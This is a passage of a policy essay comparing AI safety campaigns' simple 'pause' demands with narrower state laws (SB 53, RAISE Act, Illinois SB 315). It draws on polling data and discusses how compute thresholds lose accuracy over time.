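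Some incidents come to light only if an employee speaks up, and employees may fear for their jobs, so whistleblower rules forbid retaliation. Inspectors can check employment contracts for gagging clauses, and courts can rule on other violations. Under California's SB 53, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a reinforcement-learning team would have to rely on the state's ordinary whistleblower law.

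Third-party audits catch a company that publishes a safety policy and then ignores it. The auditor needs access to internal records, and the state needs to know that the auditor is competent and independent. But if the company writes its own policy, it can pass even a good audit by following a weak one.

Under compute reporting, developers tell a government about a large training run before the model is released. An inspector could compare the developer's figures with chip invoices and electricity bills. President Biden's 2023 executive order required such reports, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he created a voluntary review of models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce a run before it starts.

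Licensing addresses the case where everyone can see that a model is dangerous but nobody has the authority to block it. An inspector checks that the developer has a licence and that the model is the one the regulator approved. Of the targeted asks, licensing is the closest to a ban, because a regulator could ban models by never granting a licence. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators wanted the government to have this blocking power, along with a duty of care for AI companies.

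A duty of care is a form of liability that makes developers, rather than victims, pay for harm the developers could reasonably have prevented. A court decides whether the company was careful enough only after the harm occurs, and no inspector checks beforehand, so compliance is harder to verify than for any of the other asks. Liability is also nearly useless against a catastrophe that leaves no courts to enforce it.

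### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stronger. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly committee, a developer would have needed safety protocols before training, including a way to shut the whole system down. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train such a model. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

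Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when small ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of them. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessments it has made of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

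The strongest clause requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which makes any if-then commitment in that framework a legal duty. But the developer can rewrite the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore delete a promise to pause, as Anthropic did from its scaling policy in February 2026, without breaking the law.

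SB 53 is better drafted than most campaign demands. It adds up the computation from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, while PauseAI's thresholds leave open whether later training counts. But the law would barely affect the four imaginary projects. The company's new run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is less than a third of the threshold, so the company could train and release that model without filing anything. The hospital's project is even further below the threshold.

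Much of the weakening happened late. The Assembly committee listed the changes legislators had made "to address opposition concerns", and New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| SB 53: revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| SB 53: maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
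| SB 53: contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| SB 53: changing who the law covers | Attorney general could issue regulations | A state department makes recommendations to the legislature |
| RAISE Act: test for a "large" developer | Based on training compute | Revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act: maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

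The loss of protection for contractors matters because outside testers are often contractors, and they may well be the first to see something alarming.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down before signing. She pressed "substantially downward" on penalties, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting stakes "modest". The original bill also required annual safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* traces the new revenue test to California's SB 53. Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

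New York kept two provisions that California lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The compute threshold is the same as California's. Businesses that only use or build on another company's model are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

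Illinois then enacted the audits that California had cut, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law copies much of the other two and adds a yearly independent third-party audit for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, starting in 2028. Penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. Auditors will still mostly check whether companies keep commitments they wrote themselves.

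In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, under a framework that the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes as voluntary. Trade associations still opposed SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. The deleted clause in SB 53 would have required frontier developers to submit to an audit, but neither of these bills does.

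### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord's text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

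On paper this goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit. But the accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported, and it has no penalties. It neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its auditor and decide what counts as "robust". If a signatory cancelled its audit next year, nobody could take it to court for breaking the accord, whereas from 2028 Illinois could fine a large developer for skipping an audit.

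An executive order issued the same day directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits. In official American usage, a campaign to ban superintelligence may now sound like a campaign to ban AI.

### The case for narrow rules

The best argument for targeted asks is that they do less harm if the threshold is set too low. If California has made that mistake, some company will publish an unnecessary report, whereas if PauseAI's exam score is too low, a hospital has to stop its project. Targeted asks have no such advantage when the threshold is too high, because either kind of law then misses the dangerous model.

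Targeted bills also pass. The California Senate approved the final SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), and the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0, according to NBC News figures cited by anintent (2026). SB 53's supporters included Anthropic, trade unions, and two groups that campaign for much more drastic measures, the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for the other 60%.

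Once a narrow law exists, other legislators can build on it. California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement in September 2025, but Illinois enacted one ten months later, in a bill that borrowed most of its other provisions from California. A future pause would need people who know how to inspect a frontier laboratory, and annual audits are a good way to train them.

### Did narrow drafting protect SB 1047?

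The fight over SB 1047 gives little support to the claim that spelling out who must do what protects a bill politically by making it harder for opponents to describe as a ban on AI. The bill applied only to models that few companies could afford to train, and it left ordinary development lawful. But it prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Since nobody could know in advance which models that would cover, an opponent who called it a ban on some future models would have been roughly right.

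Newsom's main complaint was almost the reverse, that the bill was too narrow. Trade groups made much the same argument against SB 53 a year later, saying that it should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

SB 1047 and SB 53 have the same compute threshold and differ mainly in the duties they impose. SB 53 dropped the prohibition on release, the shutdown requirement, the auditor and the new state board to oversee the system. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. This suggests a bill's chances depend more on how little it requires of companies than on how precisely it is worded.

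Modest demands can fail too. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same 15-day deadline for incident reports. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and, for some chatbots, child protection plans, but it would not have stopped anyone from training a model. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia, who says he withdrew it, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

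### The case against

None of the three state laws requires a company to stop or slow training. A developer that discovers a frightening capability in its next model must write about it and follow its own policy, but may then continue as fast as before. The penalties will not change that decision, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. People who think the next few models could be catastrophic are right to find these laws inadequate, and it is little comfort to them that the laws passed so easily.

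Industry has also heavily shaped the laws, as the table of changes shows. Anthropic said in its letter of support that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Formalizing them has some value, because the law stops a company from quietly abandoning its safety reports when competition gets tougher. But a rule that leading companies already satisfy can't make them much safer.

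People may also mistake a first step for a solution. Newsom warned that SB 1047 might give the public "a false sense of security", but that criticism applies at least as well to the weaker law he signed. After the White House Accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it should give people "more confidence" in the technology, although no auditor had yet reported anything under it.

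A weak rule can also block a stronger one. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A safety group objected that an earlier draft, which proposed overriding state laws for three years, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress had passed neither version by early December.

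California's SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If San Francisco's supervisors agreed to the citywide pause that Stop the AI Race wants, an AI company could ask a court to strike it down under SB 53, which the Future of Life Institute supported.

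## Why mass campaigns settle on simple demands

The Future of Life Institute supported California's SB 53, a bill full of deadlines and revenue thresholds. About three weeks after the bill became law, the institute asked the public to sign a single sentence against superintelligence. It clearly knew how to ask for detailed rules, so it must have had another reason to keep the public demand so short.

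Mass campaigns settle on simple demands partly because most people will give them only a few seconds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, made this central to her case for public advocacy in 2023. She thought a message had to be short, clear and memorable. She rejected "Align AI" because alignment takes too long to explain, and "regulate AI" because people could regulate it in conflicting ways. She preferred "Pause AI" because everybody already knows what a pause is. She also argued that advocates need not write the policy, since legislatures amend every bill anyway. In her view, a campaign should convey what the law is meant to achieve and let others work on the text, so it can start before anyone has settled the details.

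Elmore is right about attention, but she overestimates how hard it is to misinterpret "pause" in a harmful way. Stuart Russell found that many people misread the 2023 pause letter as a call to ban AI research.

A short demand is also easy to pass on. In autumn 2026, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* recruited YouTube creators who together claim more than 300 million subscribers. In its two-sentence statement, the signers say that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Someone who makes videos about home-made machines can read that aloud in ten seconds without knowing technical terms such as "FLOP".

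### Agreeing without meeting

In a mass campaign, thousands of strangers have to arrive at the same demand, mostly without ever talking to one another. The economist Thomas Schelling described how people solve this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where in New York they would go to meet somebody if they had not agreed on a place. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central station. Its only special advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it too.

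"Pause" works in much the same way. A worried illustrator and a worried programmer would never independently settle on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but each can guess that other people will turn out for a pause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigners use very different tactics and disagree a lot, but share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. People worried about AI have no such common goal yet. Rogers suggested that the groups might find one if they met regularly. A slogan they all recognise gives them a shared goal without those meetings.

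The slogan can also hide their disagreements. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that political parties blur their policies to appeal to more voters. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested this idea in survey experiments published in 2009. Vague candidates generally lost no support and sometimes gained some, particularly from voters of their own party, who assumed the candidates agreed with them.

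Demands differed at PauseAI UK's march to Downing Street. One man wanted a moratorium on training larger systems. Another, Alastair, told reporters that "we need to pause now" and also asked for international regulation and collaboration, while PauseAI UK called for tighter regulation (Yeni Şafak). A minister could tighten regulation by copying SB 53, which would let every training run continue, and claim to have listened to the march.

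The creators who signed the Team Human statement gave even more varied reasons. Joseph's Machines cited the break-in at Hugging Face. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was worried about critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. These differences matter to a drafter because the reasons don't all support the same measure. A slowdown in building new models wouldn't stop today's models from producing misinformation, and data centres would still use electricity to run them.

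Felix de Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. This condition would keep the group's demand consistent if everyone meant the same thing by a pause.

### Headlines, victories and bargaining

Most people hear a campaign's demand in words chosen by journalists. After publishing its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called it "short-and-sweet" in its newsletter and listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC and others. The famous signers probably helped at least as much as the brevity. Transformer's headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, included three of them and the demand, but the institute's seven policy recommendations of 2023 would not have fitted. Reporters will shorten a long demand themselves,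 as Fortune did when it dropped the GPT-4 threshold from the 2023 letter, so a campaign that writes its own short version at least chooses which details to leave out.

Supporters also want to know whether they have won. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched between AI companies' London offices to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause. Anyone can easily look up whether a chief executive has done so. But some short demands are impossible to check. Team Human demands "one thing", that the world slow down AI. A company that releases a new model every four months instead of every three has slowed down, and so did OpenAI when it stopped training for 11 days. Supporters who think neither is enough have no agreed standard for what would be.

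Organisers have a further reason to avoid lists, which is that legislators can trade items away. California's SB 53 lost its audits and nine-tenths of its maximum penalty, and its backers could still celebrate a new law. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition to the US Senate from 10 September 2026, runs this risk. It demands five things:

- an outright ban on superintelligence
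- a pause on advanced AI development
- a Cabinet-level agency backed by an independent board of technical experts
- harsh penalties for companies that violate the ban
- a push for a worldwide ban

A senator could vote for the agency alone and truthfully tell the petitioner that she supports part of the programme, but she would have to answer yes or no to a single demand for a ban. Elmore similarly argued that every complication in a proposal gives somebody another chance to corrupt it.

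But opponents can weaken a one-word demand in a different way, by accepting the word and changing what it means. OpenAI endorsed "pacing" without naming anything that would cause it to slow down. It would have been harder to endorse a list of five specific duties with so little commitment.

These pressures all seem real, but it is hard to tell how much support a campaign gains by being vague, because campaigners rarely test vague and specific versions of the same demand. Pollsters can do this more easily.

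### What people say about a pause

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 US adults. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause on certain large-scale AI systems because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

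YouGov's first question mentioned the pause's supporters but none of its critics, so YouGov ran a second poll that split respondents into three groups. Support was 58% among those who got no background, 61% among those who read the case for a pause, and 60% among those who read both sides, so reading arguments barely changed the result. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used more balanced wording and let people answer that they were neutral. It still estimated majority support, with 51% in favor and 25% opposed. But respondents knew only how long the pause would last, and "some kinds of AI development" could mean the largest training runs or every chatbot.

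Some people may agree with whatever a pollster reads out. In a 2023 survey of Americans reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 71.0% supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 71.3% supported public campaigns to slow it down, but only 48.9% said it was too fast. At least 22% of respondents therefore supported regulation to slow AI development without saying it was too fast.

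Later polls described different pauses. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reported a 2025 question about a pause lasting until stronger regulations were in place. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported results for an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked voters about a proposal in Congress that combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

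| Poll | Sample | Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% | 13% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% | Not given |
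| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

The four results are within five points of each other, although one pause ends after six months, another when legislators act, and another perhaps never. The pollsters used different samples in different years, so the comparison is rough. Still, if people cared much about when a pause ends, the figures should differ more than this. The Data for Progress question also joined two measures, so it can't show how many voters would have accepted one without the other. (Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, so the idea is popular in both parties.)

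In the Future of Life Institute poll, 64% supported an immediate pause and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must have supported both, even though a company can't stop and continue slowly at the same time. The 64% who opposed superhuman AI on a separate question were also divided. Transformer reported that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop it, which leaves 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable. In legal terms, the first group wants a ban and the second wants a pause with an exit condition, and neither is a majority.

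Campaigners tend to read more into such numbers than they contain. Max Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Future of Life Institute). The poll found that 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The other 95% include anyone who was unsure and people who would be content with development under strict rules.

### A pause compared with narrower rules

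Targeted rules do slightly better than a pause when pollsters ask about one measure at a time. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. A bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies had 69% support and 14% opposition. When asked about oversight, 68% preferred a review process similar to the one for new drugs, which is close to licensing, and 20% preferred a light-touch approach. In another survey, reported by The Fulcrum, 77% wanted the government to be able to audit AI programs in use and require companies to fix problems, and 74% supported a new federal agency.

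If two-thirds or more of voters support nearly every safety measure, a legislator can't use these figures to decide which one to pass. The AI Policy Institute learned much more by making voters choose among three options. The first was a law prohibiting AI systems more powerful than today's "for the time being", until research proved them safe. The institute called this a ban, but the exit condition makes it a pause. The other options were no regulation and "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to build in protections against extreme risks.

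| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| "Ban" or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or "ban" | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the same temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from nothing to guardrails. The survey found a similar but weaker pattern for data centres. A local ban got 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would have to meet safety and security standards. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters who choose a ban are mostly rejecting the lack of rules, which seems right.

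However, the survey's wording gave the guardrails option an unfair advantage. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) described guardrails that would have to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from escaping human control, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee. Voters who took this description at face value had little reason to pick the ban, since guardrails offered them safety and new models. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. A defender of a pause can fairly argue that these voters would want companies to stop if the guardrails didn't work.

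Some poll answers change when respondents consider China. America's New Majority Project's *AI Development* (2024) found that two in three Americans preferred policies that limit AI development to policies that speed it up. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted development as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. However, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, which makes a mutual pause harder to argue for.

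Other pollsters found that support for caution held up better. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China, though they disagreed on who should regulate it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if the country lost its lead as a result. After reading that China might carry on without restrictions, respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey backed shared safety standards with other countries by 55% to 26%, weaker support than most measures received.

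None of these questions compares a pause that binds China with an otherwise identical pause that doesn't. A conjoint experiment could, by showing people pairs of policies whose features vary and estimating how much each feature affects their choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method for AI regulation, varying whether the purpose was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Neither that experiment nor YouGov's varied how long a pause would last, which training runs it would stop, or whether China had signed. A campaign with a modest polling budget could test whether its supporters care about the length of a pause by randomly offering half its respondents a six-month pause and the other half one that lasts until scientists agree AI is safe.

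For now, majority support for a pause isn't support for PauseAI's thresholds, the Stop the AI Race pledge or any other particular rule. But polls show that few voters want AI companies left alone. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. A politician could reasonably take this as permission to restrict AI companies quite severely, but voters who ask for restrictions may not be thinking about superintelligence. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, found that registered voters were most worried about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

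### Who wants more detail

A campaign that seeks meetings with legislators needs more than a slogan, because both supporters and opponents will ask what the law should say. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement on AI safety, thinks such a movement would "muddy the policy conversation through untractable or misguided proposals" (Transformer). Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, fears that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm a broad alliance. He gave the example of data centres' water use, on which the two sides already struggle to agree. Rogers replied that specialists underestimate how well the public can follow complex subjects.

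Legislators don't always push for precision, however. British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's loosely worded statement, and legislators who are asked only for a signature tend to like wording that leaves them a way out. They may also respond to different arguments than the public does. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI's early success in Parliament to talking about extinction, but argues that this is the wrong way to build mass pressure because campaigners must start from what people already care about. A group that follows this advice needs one message for the public and another for Parliament, and people will eventually compare the two.

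Funders may prefer specialists too, but there is little evidence for this. Critics complained that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, did not seem to support some of the main public campaigns. One of its staff acknowledged that it had published little about its thinking, so it is hard to know whether simple demands were the reason. Funders also have limited power over protest groups because, as Elmore pointed out, open letters and marches take a lot of effort but not much money.

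Experts can object to wording that other signers barely read. Sam Altman thought the 2023 pause letter lacked technical nuance, but a month later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. That statement is even shorter than the letter's demand and has no technical nuance, but it also proposes no policy for experts to dispute. Organisers can therefore satisfy fussy signatories either by making the demand exact or by removing it. Removing it is much easier, but leaves legislators without a proposal to turn into law.

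A campaign can get round the problem by naming a bill. After its five demands, the Resistbot petition asks senators to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That request is short enough to send by text message, and anyone can check the list of co-sponsors. The bill contains the definitions and penalties. But most signers will not have read it, so the petition's precision depends on the bill's drafters.

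## How a simple demand can produce the wrong rule

People who sign a petition for a bill they haven't read are trusting its drafters. Critics of mass campaigns think the trust is misplaced, and their argument has three premises:

1. Legislators who want to satisfy a campaign adopt the cheapest rule that fits its slogan.
2. That rule departs from what would actually lower the risk.
3. Once the rule is in force, it is hard to correct.

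If all three are true, a campaign can win its demand and leave people no safer for years, or even less safe.

The first premise has held up poorly so far. Legislators have mostly responded to a simple demand with something weaker or with nothing. Campaigners have been demanding a pause since March 2023, and neither Congress nor the British Parliament has enacted one. California, New York and Illinois instead passed disclosure and audit laws, which do not resemble the campaigners' slogans.

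Legislators seem to reach for a ready-made number when they draft a pause. Bernie Sanders's bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). PauseAI uses the same figure, and so does the EU, but the EU uses it to decide which developers have extra safety duties. A threshold that is good enough for that purpose may be far too crude for a criminal offence. Experts don't agree on an alternative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four leave the threshold open, and the other four would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

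### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold is a measurable stand-in for dangerous ability, but it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. In computer vision, the computation needed for a given performance halves about every nine months, by one estimate. If language models improved at that rate, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in three years, and a fixed limit of 10²⁵ would no longer stop it.

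A legislature could plan for steady drift by scheduling cuts to the limit, but it is much harder to plan for a change in how companies make models, like the one that began in about September 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until then, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, which is all the training that comes afterwards, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers then found better ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training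 and the same $2 million on post-training.

Epoch concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding. If campaigners had won a pause in the spring of 2025 through a law forbidding anyone to use more training compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 would probably still have been legal.

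OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so the comparison is an estimate, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch thought OpenAI probably used more computation in total for GPT-5, including experiments. It also expected the dip to be temporary, because companies would soon exhaust the easy gains from post-training and go back to larger runs. A fixed limit can therefore fail to cover one generation of models but apply to the next.

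A training limit also misses the computation that a finished model uses at inference, which companies can increase by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Samar Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation at inference. None of the EU's threshold, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code imposes duties based on inference. Ansari would still keep compute thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. That seems right, because a false alarm then leads only to an unneeded examination, whereas a threshold that decides what people may build could block a harmless model.

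A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If trends continue, around 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, and over 200 will by 2030. A law that used it would gradually cover ordinary products while the most efficient developers stayed below it.

### Data centres as a substitute

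On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). These results may not be victories for people who want AI to slow down.

Most of the voters had other reasons. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. Landes also mentions noise, and describes a vote against a nearby server campus as a decision about permits and who pays.

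Many of the measures are reasonable rules about bills and noise, but they would be poorly suited to reducing AI risk. A common version caps a data centre at 25 megawatts. A 2023 AI chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the ten thousand chips in the imaginary company's new run would need around 14 megawatts, well under the cap. The company could also avoid the cap by building in the next county. Yet the cap would block a larger centre that only stored photographs and streamed films.

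The caps offer some support for the first premise. The National Law Review reports that they roughly separate what the public thinks of as a normal data centre from the enormous new ones, and that critics doubt they have a clear technical basis. It also expects existing data centres to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents, so the companies that built early may gain.

People simplified the results as they repeated them. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) counted only "at least six" localities that voted specifically for a construction ban. The other measures included moratoria, energy limits and requirements for public approval, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

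A politician could easily treat AI and data centres as one issue. In an NBC exit poll cited by Engadget, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the figure doesn't show how many were thinking about AI itself. The White House has already obtained a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies made voluntary commitments on power supply and infrastructure costs. The pledge may help with electricity bills, but it doesn't address what AI models can do.

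Data-centre limits do have one advantage over most pause proposals, which leave out the accumulation of chips. A halt to training lets companies keep stockpiling chips to use when it ends. A national limit on new data centres would slow that stockpiling, though forty towns can't do this by themselves.

### Pauses that stop only some of the work

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote *We're not ready* partly to separate the pause he wanted from those he expected governments to adopt. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. His ideal was a global halt to work on more capable general AI, including the chips and algorithms most useful for it. He feared that campaigning for a pause might instead produce one of four partial versions:

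- some countries stop and researchers move to others
- large training runs stop while post-training, algorithms and hardware keep improving
- the rules have so many loopholes that only conscientious people obey them
- governments pass nothing, or aim at the wrong activity, for example restricting release but not training

He then considered an American law, with broad public support, that would stop training runs above the level of the day's best models until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risk. He thought this "probably a good thing" even with weak enforcement, no progress abroad and no limits on hardware or post-training. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced and the next president would probably overturn it. He said he had little confidence in either judgement.

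The two halts could have identical wording. Karnofsky preferred the first largely because a law with public support would show other countries that America took the danger seriously, so mass campaigns are important to his case. The best reply is that another government might instead see an opportunity and speed up. Karnofsky's view of executive orders has held up well. Biden's order introduced what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the "first living example" of a compute threshold, and Trump revoked it within fifteen months. The halt Karnofsky preferred now looks much weaker, because it does not restrict post-training. That gap was tolerable in 2023, but two years later a developer could use post-training to build a better model than the ones the law had stopped.

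A recent example of the loophole problem came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because it feared that the least careful developers would set the pace. This concern is a serious objection to a voluntary halt, but it applies equally to a voluntary audit. Governments can address it through inspections and penalties, whether or not the campaign's slogan was simple.

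In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which is a partial precedent for a country stopping alone. Scientists abroad or with private money could legally carry on.

### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

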